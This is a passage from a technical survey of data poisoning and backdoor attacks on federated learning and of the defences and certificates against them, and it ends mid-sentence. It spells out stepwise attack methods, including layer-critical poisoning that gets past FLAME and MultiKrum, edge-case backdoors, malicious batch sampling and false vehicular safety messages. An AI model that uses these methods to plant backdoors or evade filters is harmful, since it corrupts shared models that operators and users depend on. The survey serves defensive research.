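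### Inputs that honest clients rarely have

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, replied directly to Sun and colleagues. In the handwriting test, honest clients could correct the backdoor because they had correctly labelled examples of the same inputs. Wang and colleagues therefore used "edge cases", inputs that honest clients seldom or never have. Formally, every edge-case input x has probability at most p under the normal data distribution, for some small p > 0. For images, they labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes "truck", because CIFAR-10 contains planes but none in that airline's colours. For digits, they labelled 7s from old Swedish church records "1".

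They tested two kinds of attacker. One poisons only the data and trains normally, mixing edge cases with ordinary images. The other also controls training and repeatedly pulls the malicious model w back towards the global model G:

w ← G + (w − G) · min(1, δ/‖w − G‖)

If δ is no larger than the server's clipping limit, clipping never changes the update. The attacker can combine this with model replacement by scaling the update up to the limit.

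With suitable limits, attackers who controlled training got past norm clipping, Krum, MultiKrum, the geometric median and weak differential privacy, even though they took part in only one round in ten. Data poisoning alone usually failed against Krum and MultiKrum, because it produced unusually large updates, but it worked against clipping and the geometric median. Attacks took longer when the attacker took part less often, but they succeeded if training went on long enough. Across the five tasks, 0.5–1% of clients were enough to plant a backdoor.

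The attack weakened when honest clients held correctly labelled edge cases, though it remained fairly strong when they held half of them. The two groups' results are therefore compatible. Clipping slows the attacker, and honest examples of the targeted input undo the damage between attacks. An edge-case attacker looks for inputs with few such examples.

Krum worked against data poisoning, but it also excluded some honest clients. When Wang and colleagues gave some honest clients correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes, Krum never selected those clients' updates. In another test, an honest client had 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW airline planes. Krum excluded both this client and the attacker, so the model did poorly on WOW planes. The median caused the same problem for the phone with the minority language.

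### Can a defender find the backdoor in the finished model?

Wang and colleagues also made a theoretical case that backdoors are hard to avoid and hard to detect. It starts from adversarial examples, the slightly altered inputs used in evasion attacks. Their theorem says that if changes smaller than ε can make a network misclassify every chosen input, then changing one layer's weights W can produce the same mistakes on the unaltered inputs, and the change satisfies

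‖W − W′‖ ≤ ε · √m / ρ

where m is the number of backdoor inputs and ρ measures how distinct the layer's outputs are for different inputs. The new weights leave the answers on all the clean examples unchanged. Wang and colleagues conclude that preventing backdoors is at least as hard as preventing adversarial examples, a problem that nobody has solved.

The theorem, however, requires the layer's outputs to be linearly independent across all the clean and backdoor examples, so the layer needs at least as many neurons as there are examples. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, that means more than 50,000 neurons. The experiments show that attackers can plant backdoors in ordinary networks anyway, but the bound does not explain why.

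On detection, they prove that checking whether a network f agrees with the correct labelling function g on every input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly for every possible network. This is a limited obstacle in practice, because a proof about the hardest cases may not apply to networks produced by ordinary training. The check also doesn't distinguish backdoors from ordinary errors, since a clean model that makes a few mistakes also disagrees with g.

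Another result is that defenders who follow gradients to search for a backdoor, as Neural Cleanse does, can miss one that affects only a tiny region of the possible inputs. For example, a network might fail only on images whose average brightness is above three quarters of the maximum. If an image has 100 pixels and each takes a random value, fewer than four images in a million qualify. On all other images, the network's output gives no hint of where to look, so the gradient does not lead the search to the backdoor. Real images are not random pixels, however, and the argument applies to defenders who don't know what to look for. A defender who suspects a particular kind of rare input can collect examples and test them.

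### Parameters that honest clients leave alone

A backdoor lasts longer if honest clients rarely change the parameters that encode it. Zhang and colleagues explain in their 2025 benchmark of federated attacks that most of the length of a typical gradient comes from a small share of the parameters. In Neurotoxin (2022), the attacker looks at how the global model is changing, picks the parameters that change least and trains the backdoor only into those.

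Suppose honest training moves one parameter by 0.5 per round and another by 0.001. If an attacker adds 0.2 to each, honest clients can cancel the first change in a single round but need about 200 rounds to cancel the second. Neurotoxin also limits the length of its updates, so clipping removes less from them. It relies on the parameters that honest clients barely change now staying that way after the attacker leaves. When Lian and colleagues adapted the attack for their tests, it did worse than an ordinary backdoor attack by a single client, but they caution that their version may be weaker than the tuned original.

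### Four filters for backdoors

FoolsGold, FLTrust, DeepSight and FLAME check the updates for traces that a backdoor, or a group of attackers, might leave. Like Krum and other more general rules, they don't work with basic secure aggregation.

FoolsGold assumes that attackers' updates resemble each other more than honest clients' updates do, because an attacker with many fake clients usually trains them all for the same purpose. The server adds up each client's updates over several rounds and measures the cosine similarity between clients, using the output-layer parameters that most affect the prediction. If two clients have totals of (3, 4) and (6, 8), their similarity is 1, and FoolsGold gives both less weight in the average. Clients with totals of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a similarity of 0 and keep their weight. The method works only if honest clients have varied data and the server can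 recognise clients when they return. It doesn't detect an attacker with only one client, because no other client sends similar updates.

FLTrust requires a small clean dataset on the server. In each round, the server trains on these data to produce its own update g₀, and gives client i a trust score

Sᵢ = max(0, cos(gᵢ, g₀))

It then rescales every update to the length of g₀ and averages them, using the scores as weights. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0), where the first number improves the main task and the second strengthens a backdoor. An honest client sends (1, 0) and an attacker sends (60, 80). The honest client's score is 1 and the attacker's is 0.6. Rescaling leaves the honest update unchanged and reduces the attacker's to (0.6, 0.8). The weighted average is (0.85, 0.30), compared with (30.5, 40) for a plain average of the original updates. FLTrust therefore stops model replacement, but part of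 the backdoor remains in the combined update because the attacker's update also helps the main task. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *FAROS* that a server can rarely collect a clean dataset without undermining the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide.

DeepSight relies on updates from poisoned data forming separate clusters. To estimate what kind of data each client trained on, it compares how strongly different parts of the output layer changed, how the new models' predictions differ, and the angles between updates. It then groups similar clients and excludes groups with many suspicious members. Honest clients usually cause noticeable changes in more parts of the output layer, presumably because their data are more varied. An attacker may reduce this difference by mixing enough ordinary data with the poison.

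FLAME assumes that most clients are honest and that their updates point in similar directions. The server groups the updates by angle, keeps the main group, clips its members to the median length and adds noise. If five updates have lengths of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 100, for example, clipping reduces the last two to 2. FLAME estimates how much noise it needs to remove what is left of a backdoor, to lose less accuracy than a larger, fixed amount would. If a malicious update is close in angle to the honest ones and no longer than the median, only the noise can weaken it. CRFL also uses clipping and noise, but comes with a certificate.

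### Attacks on a few layers

FLAME measures the angle between whole updates. Suppose an update consists of 100 equally large parts and the attacker flips the sign of five of them. The altered update still has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the original. If those five parts are enough to carry a backdoor, FLAME may not detect the change.

*Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers* (2023) showed that an attack on selected layers can get past defences. On CIFAR-10 with similar data on all clients, MultiKrum accepted 94% of the malicious updates and FLAME accepted 99%. The attack succeeded about 95% of the time against MultiKrum and 90–98% against FLAME, depending on the test. An attacker who instead tried to keep the whole model close to normal got no updates past MultiKrum.

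Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, developed the idea further. Their attacker works as follows:

1. Train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data.
2. Replace one layer at a time in the poisoned model with the same layer from the clean model, and measure how far the backdoor's success rate falls.
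3. Starting with the layer that caused the largest drop, copy poisoned layers into the clean model until it reaches 80% of the poisoned model's success rate.
4. Freeze the other layers and retrain the copied ones so that they fit the rest of the network.
5. Send the copied layers, and fill in the others with the average from the malicious clients' clean models.

The simulation had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. Against FLAME, a ResNet-18 network gave the attacker's answer 96.98% of the time. The BadNets attack reached 7.22% against the same defence, and DBA reached 3.88%. With VGG-19, the attack succeeded 88.08% of the time against MultiKrum, compared with 56.81% for the 2023 attack.

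In these experiments, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. Foroughi and colleagues also tuned the attack's main settings against FLAME on ResNet-18, so the result of almost 97% is close to the attack's best case. Even so, anyone who tested FLAME only with BadNets and DBA would have concluded that it nearly eliminates backdoors.

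### Sunglasses as a trigger

In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) argue that tests with artificial patches also make defences look better than they are. Their attack, SABLE, uses an image-editing model to add a natural-looking object to a photograph. The trigger is a pair of black sunglasses in a task that classifies hair colour, and a small blue cap above a stop sign in one that classifies German traffic signs. The attacker could reproduce either trigger in front of a camera.

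In SABLE, the malicious clients, typically 10–20% of the total, train with a four-part loss. It rewards correct answers on clean images and the attacker's answer on edited ones, pushes the features of the two versions apart, and keeps the model close to the global one. SABLE also weakens changes to the parameters that matter most for clean images, much like Neurotoxin. Herath and colleagues report high success rates and near-normal clean accuracy under plain averaging, trimmed mean, MultiKrum, FLAME and the newer defence FilterFL.

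SABLE was compared with a simpler attack that lacked the extra parts of its loss, so its lead doesn't show how much the sunglasses themselves contributed. Sunglasses also have drawbacks as a trigger because they are common. Honest clients may have correctly labelled photographs of people wearing them, which would tend to weaken the backdoor, and an operator who checked accuracy on such photographs would probably notice the backdoor.

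### Adjusting the filter every round

FAROS, the defence by Hu and colleagues, is designed for attackers who vary how stealthy they are. It builds on an earlier method called Scope, which raises each entry of a normalised gradient to a power φ before comparing clients. With φ = 2, entries of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, so large entries stand out more. Scope keeps φ fixed. If φ is too low, a stealthy backdoor stays hidden, but if it is too high, honest clients with unusual data look malicious. FAROS sets it anew in each round:

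φ = 1 + (φ_max − 1) · exp(−k · D)

D measures how widely the updates scatter around their average direction, and k controls how quickly φ falls as they scatter more. FAROS magnifies the differences between updates when they are close together, a possible sign of a stealthy attack, and magnifies them less when they are far apart.

The server then looks for a core group of clients whose updates are most similar to each other, uses the group's centre as its reference and removes updates that differ too much from it. Scope started from a single client, which could be the wrong one. Hu and colleagues report lower attack success and higher ordinary accuracy than existing defences across several datasets and attacks.

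FAROS assumes that most clients in each round are honest, and it trusts a core group of clients whose updates are most similar. Even with an honest majority, a few attackers who send nearly identical updates could form that core group if the honest clients have varied data. FoolsGold instead treats close similarity as a warning sign.

### More attackers or a better trigger?

The original DBA comparison set four attackers, each with a piece of the trigger, against one attacker with the whole trigger, so both the trigger and the number of malicious updates differed. Lian and colleagues examined 19 studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared attackers using a split trigger with the same number using the whole trigger. They then made this comparison themselves in 875 training runs, most with 100 clients, from which the server picked ten per round.

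Adding attackers raised the success rate in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had less effect, changing the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the researchers tuned both versions equally. Without equal tuning, splitting looked up to 56 points worse on some small networks, but that gap disappeared when the attackers trained for longer.

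They also repeated a version of DBA's own test on CIFAR-10, in which attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 further rounds with only honest clients, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a lone attacker who had sent one update, which matches the advantage that DBA's inventors reported. But four attackers who each used the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the same lone attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. The study therefore overturns the conclusion that splitting the trigger made DBA strong and persistent, since most of the advantage came from sending more malicious updates.

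Nor did splitting hide the attack from the server. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with four attackers, who did not scale their updates.

| Defence | Success, whole trigger | Success, split trigger | Malicious updates accepted, whole / split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiKrum | 9.4% | 3.0% | 5.2% / 3.6% |
| Clipping and noise | 71.5% | 60.7% | 100% / 100% |
| FLAME | 27.7% | 8.8% | 21.8% / 16.6% |
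| FLTrust | 20.6% | 6.6% | 63.5% / 58.2% |

FLTrust accepted almost three times as many malicious updates as FLAME but left a weaker backdoor, probably because it also scales updates down and gives doubtful ones less weight. The number of malicious updates a filter catches is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects the model.

Splitting the trigger did help in some cases. In DBA's layout, where the four bars are close together, the split trigger's success rate was 9.6 points lower than the whole trigger's on ResNet-18 after 100 honest rounds. When Lian and colleagues moved the bars to the four corners of the image, it was 16.6 points higher. After they used Neural Cleanse to find the trigger and trained the model to ignore it, the corner version still worked 58.4% of the time, compared with 35.4% for the whole trigger.

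The split attack also produced a backdoor that a single piece of the trigger could often activate. The best single piece typically achieved 86% of the success rate of all four together, compared with 19% when the attackers had trained on the whole trigger. A defence could in principle stop the full trigger from working but leave a single piece that still works. That did not happen in these repair tests, but Lian and colleagues checked how 15 papers used DBA and found that none had tested single pieces.

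The experiments used only small image patches as triggers, and only plain averaging except in the tests of defences. The researchers ran each setting five times. They added the corner layout after seeing the main results, so they present its result as exploratory. It is still unknown whether splitting helps with semantic triggers, or with text triggers in federated instruction tuning.

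## 2017 to 2024: what certified defences prove

Most of the defences described so far did well against the attacks their designers tried and worse against later ones. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) argued that more testing cannot solve this problem, because the range of possible attacks is almost unlimited and a defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against the next one. The paper sought a bound that would hold for a whole class of attacks, including those not yet invented.

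Most later certificates apply to one prediction at a time. Let g(D, x) be the system's answer to the input x after training on the dataset D. A certificate with bound r guarantees that

g(D′, x) = g(D, x) for every dataset D′ within distance r of D

Distance can mean the number of examples that differ, the total change to the pixels or, in federated learning, the number of malicious clients. Certified accuracy at r is the share of test inputs that the system classifies correctly with a certificate of at least r. No attack within distance r can push accuracy below that figure, even if the attacker could prepare a different set of poisons for every input.

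The defender calculates a certificate from the data at hand. If those data differ from the clean data by no more than r, the certificate guarantees that the clean data would have produced the same answer. It does not show whether the data contain poison, and someone still has to judge whether an attacker could exceed r. The answer may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to poisoning.

### A bound for filtered data

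Steinhardt and colleagues studied a defender who discards every example outside a permitted region F, as the distance and slab filters do, and then trains a linear classifier. If the attacker adds poisons equal to a fraction ε of the clean data D, the average test loss is at most about

min over θ of [ L(D, θ) + ε · (largest loss ℓ(y, f(x, θ)) of any example in F) ]

The first term is the model's average loss on clean data, and the second is the most that permitted poisons could add. If the clean loss is 0.05, the worst permitted example has a loss of 2 and ε is 3%, the bound is 0.11. The algorithm finds the minimum by repeatedly picking the permitted example with the highest loss and adjusting the model to reduce that loss. The examples it picks also form an attack, so researchers can compare the bound with the damage an attacker can actually do.

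The bound is approximate because it assumes that training loss is close to test loss and that the filter discards no clean examples that matter much. It also requires a convex loss, which rules out training a deep network.

The first tests used an idealised filter that knew the true class centres. On handwritten 1s and 7s and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, an attack with 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, because the many irrelevant words made it easier for the attacker to build harmful examples that passed the filter.

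A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets with up to 5% poison. With 30%, an attacker could shift the estimated centres and raise the error on the digits to 40%, above the 7% limit for the idealised filter.

This certificate bounds average loss, so it cannot rule out targeted attacks or backdoors, which hardly change the average. Calculating it also requires a clean copy of the data, so it is most useful for testing a filter before deployment. Koh and colleagues left open whether the framework could include other filters, such as loss-based ones.

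### One example, one vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certified individual predictions, and their method works with deep networks:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups, using a fixed calculation on the example itself, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Let the models vote on each test input. If there is a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed order wins.

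Adding or removing an example changes only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 100 models vote on a photograph, with 60 for "dog" and 40 for "fish". Nine inserted poisons can at worst switch nine votes, which leaves "dog" ahead by 51 to 49. Ten can produce a tie at 50. If "dog" comes first in the order, it still wins, so the certificate covers ten inserted examples. If "fish" comes first, it covers nine. In general, the bound is

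⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the top two classes, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. (With more than two classes, the defender takes the smallest bound over all rivals.)

The clean-label attacks in earlier sections often poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 of its 50,000 images. A bound of ten images covers only 0.02%. If the attacker alters existing images, the bound covers only five, because each alteration counts as one removal and one insertion and can affect two groups.

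Even a unanimous vote of k models certifies a prediction against at most k/2 insertions or removals. To certify a prediction against 500 altered images, the defender needs at least 2,000 models, each trained on about 25 images. Levine and Feizi's results show how much accuracy falls long before that point. The table gives the number of insertions or removals for which at least half of the test images were correctly classified and certified.

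| Dataset | Models | Insertions or removals covered | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 448 | 95.85% |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 509 | 93.36% |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 20 | 89.20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 9 | 70.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 5 | 55.65% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | none | 44.52% |

MNIST digits are so easy to recognise that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them, but CIFAR-10 photographs require many more examples. The main drawback is lower accuracy rather than training time, since each CIFAR-10 model in the 50-model version took about a minute and a half to train.

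The vote may withstand many more poisons than the certificate covers, because the proof assumes that a single poison can make a model give any answer the attacker wants. In a later experiment with 500 gradient-matching poisons, a related voting method with 250 models limited the attack's success rate to 10%, though the method's accuracy was only 70.2%. The guarantee does not cover this result.

Levine and Feizi obtained much larger bounds for attackers who can only flip labels. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half of the test images against 392 label flips, with a clean accuracy of 89.02%. This version of their defence also trains every model on all the images without their labels, so the guarantee holds only if the images have not been tampered with. It therefore does not cover clean-label attacks, which alter the images.

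The main version covers backdoors if the trigger would not fool the models without poisoned training data, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains. The defender can then calculate the certificate for the image with the trigger in place, but cannot do so in advance without knowing the trigger.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained better bounds by using each example in several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an unproven upper limit on how much poison any defence can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, Finite Aggregation and the method it improves on are within a constant factor of that limit, provided that the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Much larger improvements may therefore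 be impossible, although a constant factor could still make a large practical difference.

### Noise over the training set

Randomised smoothing limits the size of the attacker's changes instead of their number. The defender makes many copies of the training set, adds fresh random noise to each and trains a model on every copy. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's changes, noisy copies of the clean and poisoned datasets are hard to tell apart, so the vote can shift only slightly. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certificate covers a total change of

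r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where p is a lower limit on the share of models that vote for the winning class, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 90%, r is 0.32. This is the Euclidean length of all the pixel changes in the whole training set taken together.

That is a very small budget. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a single CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 uses 0.43. Levine and Feizi made the same objection to an early smoothing method by Weber and colleagues, later called RAB. RAB's largest reported certificate for telling 1s from 7s covered a total change of 2 pixels across 13,007 images.

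### Denoising with a diffusion model

Training on noisy images also lowers accuracy. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, reduced this loss in accuracy by adding noise to the images and then cleaning them with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. The noise obscures the attacker's precise pixel changes, and the diffusion model reconstructs a plausible image without them. The defender has to trust that nobody has poisoned the diffusion model itself.

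The defence was tested against seven attacks, with 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and 100 runs per attack. The attacker knew the victim's network and could change each pixel by up to 16 on a 0 to 255 scale. The first five attacks in the table target fine-tuning, and the last two target training from scratch. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by clean accuracy.

| Attack | No defence | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.25 |
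|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 68.8% / 93.6% | 0% / 93.3% | 0% / 92.7% |
| Convex Polytope | 12.2% / 93.7% | 0% / 93.3% | 0% / 92.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 100% / 93.5% | 0% / 93.3% | 0% / 92.7% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 1% / 93.2% | 0% / 93.3% | 0% / 92.6% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 7% / 93.4% | 0% / 93.3% | 0% / 92.6% |
| Gradient matching | 65% / 92.3% | 9% / 86.5% | 3% / 71.9% |
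| Sleeper Agent | 35% / 92.4% | 17% / 86.1% | 8% / 73.0% |

Hong and colleagues summarise these results as a fall in attack success to 0–16% with a negligible loss of accuracy. That is fair for the fine-tuning tests, although two of the five attacks there hardly worked even without denoising. When the victim trained from scratch, weak denoising lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, and denoising with σ = 0.25 lowered it by about 20. Accuracy fell less when training started from a network already trained on ImageNet. With σ = 0.25, accuracy in the gradient-matching test was 79% and the attack never succeeded.

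Some success rates were also above the 0–16% range. When the attacker's limit applied to the overall change to an image instead of to each pixel, gradient matching still succeeded 54% of the time at σ = 0.1. Sleeper Agent's success rate rose from 40.5% without a defence to 66.5%. At σ = 0.25, gradient matching's rate fell to 10% and Sleeper Agent's to 19.5%.

In practice, the defender denoises the data once and trains one model, so none of these success rates comes from the certificate. To obtain certificates, Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 CIFAR-10 models, which took 1.7 days of GPU time at 15 seconds each. Even with that many models, the attacks in the table are far larger than the certificate could cover. Changing every pixel by 16/255 gives one image a Euclidean change of about 3.5, and 500 such images a combined change of about 78. With σ = 1 and 99.9% of the models in agreement,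 the certificate would cover a combined change of only about 3.1.

Hong and colleagues acknowledge an "extremely large gap" between what they can certify and what existing attacks achieve. They suggest that the attacks don't use all the changes they are allowed, or that a better proof could give a larger bound. The certificate covers targeted poisoning but not triggers added to test images, so only experiments support the defence's effect on backdoors. All seven attacks tested are older than the defence, so the experiments don't show how well it withstands poisons designed to survive denoising.

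In the same comparison, friendly noise, which has no certificate, did slightly better than denoising against the two attacks on training from scratch. It limited the success rate of gradient matching to 8%, with an accuracy of 87.6%, and that of Sleeper Agent to 14%, with an accuracy of 87.4%. Denoising was clearly better against Bullseye Polytope, which succeeded 0% of the time, compared with 10% under friendly noise.

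### Certificates for federated learning

These certificates are of little use in federated learning. They assume a limit on changes to the training data, but the server never receives the examples, and a client can send any update regardless of its data. The guarantees for Krum and the median hold even when some clients send arbitrary updates, but they concern the model's parameters or its progress in training, and a small error in the parameters can still change a prediction.

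Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certified predictions against backdoors of limited size. In every round, the server averages the updates, shortens the resulting parameter vector if it is too long and adds random noise. (Norm clipping, by contrast, shortens each client's update.) After training, the server makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and lets them vote. If R attackers all behave in the same way, the certificate covers any backdoor pattern whose length is less than

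(σ / (R · a · L)) · √( −ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²) / (2Π) )

Here σ is the noise in the round of the attack, p₁ and p₂ are bounds on the vote shares of the top two classes, and L limits how quickly the gradient changes with the data. The factor a is the product of each attacker's weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data. Π shrinks with every later round of honest training because the added noise gradually erases the effect of the attack. Doubling the number of attackers, or the factor by which they enlarge their updates, halves the permitted length.

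The server must therefore assume values for quantities that the attacker chooses. The proof also assumes a convex loss and requires all attackers to act once, in the same round, by training normally on poisoned data and scaling the result. The experiments used only logistic regression, a linear classifier, on digits, handwritten characters and loan records. Xie and colleagues suggest that the analysis could extend to attacks at regular intervals.

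More noise gives a larger bound but a less accurate model. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer backdoor attack. When the noise was high enough for the certified length to cover the whole trigger, CRFL stopped the attack, but accuracy dropped severely. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports larger bounds than CRFL and somewhat higher accuracy in tests with 10 and 20 clients.

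Voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what malicious clients send. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) trained many shared models, each on a random selection of clients, and let them vote. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a version that works like partition aggregation. The server assigns each client to one group by its permanent user ID and trains a separate model for each group, using any aggregation rule. One client can change at most one vote, so the bound in the 60–40 example is now nine or ten malicious clients.

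With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, FLCert's certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% against 100 malicious clients. With non-IID data, it was about 74%. In the same comparison, CRFL's certified accuracy was zero with a single malicious client, because the researchers allowed that client to change its data without limit. CRFL's guarantee covers only limited changes, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within that limit.

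FLCert need not increase the computation clients do in training, because each client helps train only its own group's model, which learns from fewer clients and converges sooner. In one test, about 100 rounds per group were enough, compared with about 1,000 for a single shared model. However, the system has to store 500 models and run them all for each prediction. It is also less accurate than a single shared model when there is no attack, because each group has little data.

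Plain averaging within each group is compatible with secure aggregation. However, groups in the MNIST test had two members on average, and in a group of two, either member could subtract its own update from the sum and recover the other's.

The number of groups also limits FLCert's use on phones. Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee requires at least twice as many models as malicious clients. If 0.01% of a keyboard app's one billion installations are malicious, that is 100,000 clients, which would require at least 200,000 models. Fake clients also count towards the malicious total. FLCert is easier to justify for a group of hospitals that know each other, but ten hospitals can form at most ten groups, and with ten groups each hospital would train alone.

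### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) certifies ordinary training, without a vote or added noise, against attackers who alter examples within a limit and attackers who insert arbitrary ones. It tracks a range for each parameter that includes every value the permitted poison could produce. If all models within those ranges give the same answer, the prediction is safe. Because the ranges may also include models that no attack could produce, the method can fail to certify a safe prediction.

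*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to remove that slack by writing the whole training process as one optimisation problem. It claims to give the first general framework for standard training that is both sound and complete, meaning it certifies a prediction if and only if no permitted attack can change it. Such problems usually become much harder to solve as the number of variables grows, so exact certification is difficult for large networks.

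*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) gives the newest certificate, which assumes limits on both the number of poisons and the size of each change. Every model trains on a random sample of the data with added noise. Suppose 260 of 13,000 images are poisoned, each by a Euclidean change of at most 1. Without sampling, the noise would have to cover a total change of up to √260, or about 16. A random sample of 100 images contains two poisons on average, with a total change of up to about 1.4. The proof combines the results for every possible number of poisons in the sample, using the probability of each number. For backdoors, it also includes the change the trigger makes to the test image.

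On handwritten 1s and 7s, certified accuracy against a clean-label backdoor was over 45% with 2% of the training data poisoned, while RAB's fell to zero at much lower poisoning rates. This is a large improvement on RAB, but a classifier that always predicted "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, because poisoning could not change its predictions.

The method trains 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. It does not cover inserted or deleted examples. Its advantage over plain random sampling fades as the permitted changes grow, and on MNIST it almost disappeared when the attacker could change each image by 2. The main CIFAR-10 tests allowed a change of 0.5 per image, about a seventh of what was allowed for the attacks in Hong and colleagues' table.

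## 2024 to 2026: correctly labelled poison in federated learning, and poisoned language models

A federated server can look for manipulated updates, and clients can look for wrong labels in their own data. A malicious client can avoid both checks by running the normal training program on altered but correctly labelled images, such as those used in feature collision. It then sends a genuine gradient calculated from plausible data, so the update would pass even if the server could verify that the client had run the official program.

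A client can also bias the update without altering any example. Suppose it has ten correctly labelled examples. Eight push a parameter up by 1, and two unusual ones push it down by 1. Training on all ten gives an average update of +0.6, but training on only the two unusual ones gives −1. An honest client that has only unusual examples of this kind would also send −1, so a robust aggregation rule can't exclude the malicious client without excluding the honest one.

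### Choosing which examples to train on

*BadSampler* (Liu, Wang and Yuan, 2024) is an attack based on this principle. A training program normally picks the examples for each batch at random, so that the batch's gradient matches that of the whole dataset on average. BadSampler replaces this random choice with a harmful one. The attacker must read the client's data but never changes them.

In the simpler version, the attacker uses a substitute network to measure how difficult each example is, then trains only on the hardest ones. With batches of 32, the main tests used a pool of 64 images. In the other version, a reinforcement-learning program chooses a level of difficulty μ and picks each example i with a probability proportional to

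exp(−½ · ((ℓᵢ − μ)/σ)²)

Here ℓᵢ is the substitute network's error on the example, and σ is 0.2. If μ is 0.9, an example with an error of 0.9 is about seven times as likely to enter the batch as one with an error of 0.5. The program receives a reward when the substitute network's loss on separate validation data rises. Repeated training on such examples makes the shared model lose what it had learned from the others, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

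The experiments had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. The table gives a small network's test accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 59.1% without an attack. The BadSampler column gives results for the reinforcement-learning version.

| Defence | Label flipping | Attack by Fang and colleagues | BadSampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain averaging) | 57.2% | 52.1% | 39.8% |
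| Trimmed mean | 58.9% | 55.0% | 49.0% |
| Krum | 59.0% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| FoolsGold | 57.5% | 54.1% | 48.0% |
| FLTrust | 59.0% | 56.7% | 50.1% |

Liu and colleagues compared every defence with the same baseline accuracy of 59.1%, although a defence can lower accuracy by itself. That probably matters little here, since accuracy under Krum and FLTrust was still 59.0% when the attackers only flipped labels. The average cosine distance between a malicious client's gradient and an honest one was 0.89, compared with 1.12 between two honest gradients. This helps to explain why the filters did so badly, because a rule that rejects distant updates has no grounds for rejecting the malicious ones.

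The attack was less well hidden in other ways. It was meant to keep training accuracy high, but training accuracy fell from 63.7% to 49.2% under plain averaging. The attack was better hidden on ResNet-18, where training accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.9% and test accuracy from 67.1% to 56.7%. An operator would probably notice such a drop in test accuracy, but would not know which clients had caused it.

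The attacker also needs more access than the phrase "clean-label data poisoning" suggests. Replacing the sampler means changing the client's software, and Shejwalkar and colleagues thought an attacker could do this on at most 0.01% of phones. In BadSampler's main tests, 10% of clients were malicious. With 5%, accuracy fell by 8.6 percentage points, compared with 19.3 at 10%. The paper reports no results for shares near 0.01%.

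### False safety messages between cars

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who alters the data. Cars broadcast safety messages about their position, speed and acceleration, and some of these messages are false. Each car trains a small network on up to 22 features to tell benign messages from malicious ones. The cars have no central server, so each averages its model with those of the cars it can reach.

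The attack has three steps:

1. Find the features that most influence the classifier.
2. For each of these features, choose a value higher than more than 99% of those in malicious messages.
3. Write these values into 10% of the benign messages and leave the label "benign" in place.

The model learns to accept the extreme values as benign, so the attacker can write the same values into a malicious message to get it past the classifier. This is a backdoor, because the fixed set of values works as a trigger, although Sagduyu and colleagues describe the attack as having no explicit trigger. It is also doubtful whether the labels stay clean, because "benign" in this dataset means physically consistent, and a message with several values taken from the extremes of falsified ones may no longer be.

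In the experiments, attack success rose with the number of compromised cars, while accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed. As a defence, each car gives every message labelled benign a weighted sum of five scores before training:

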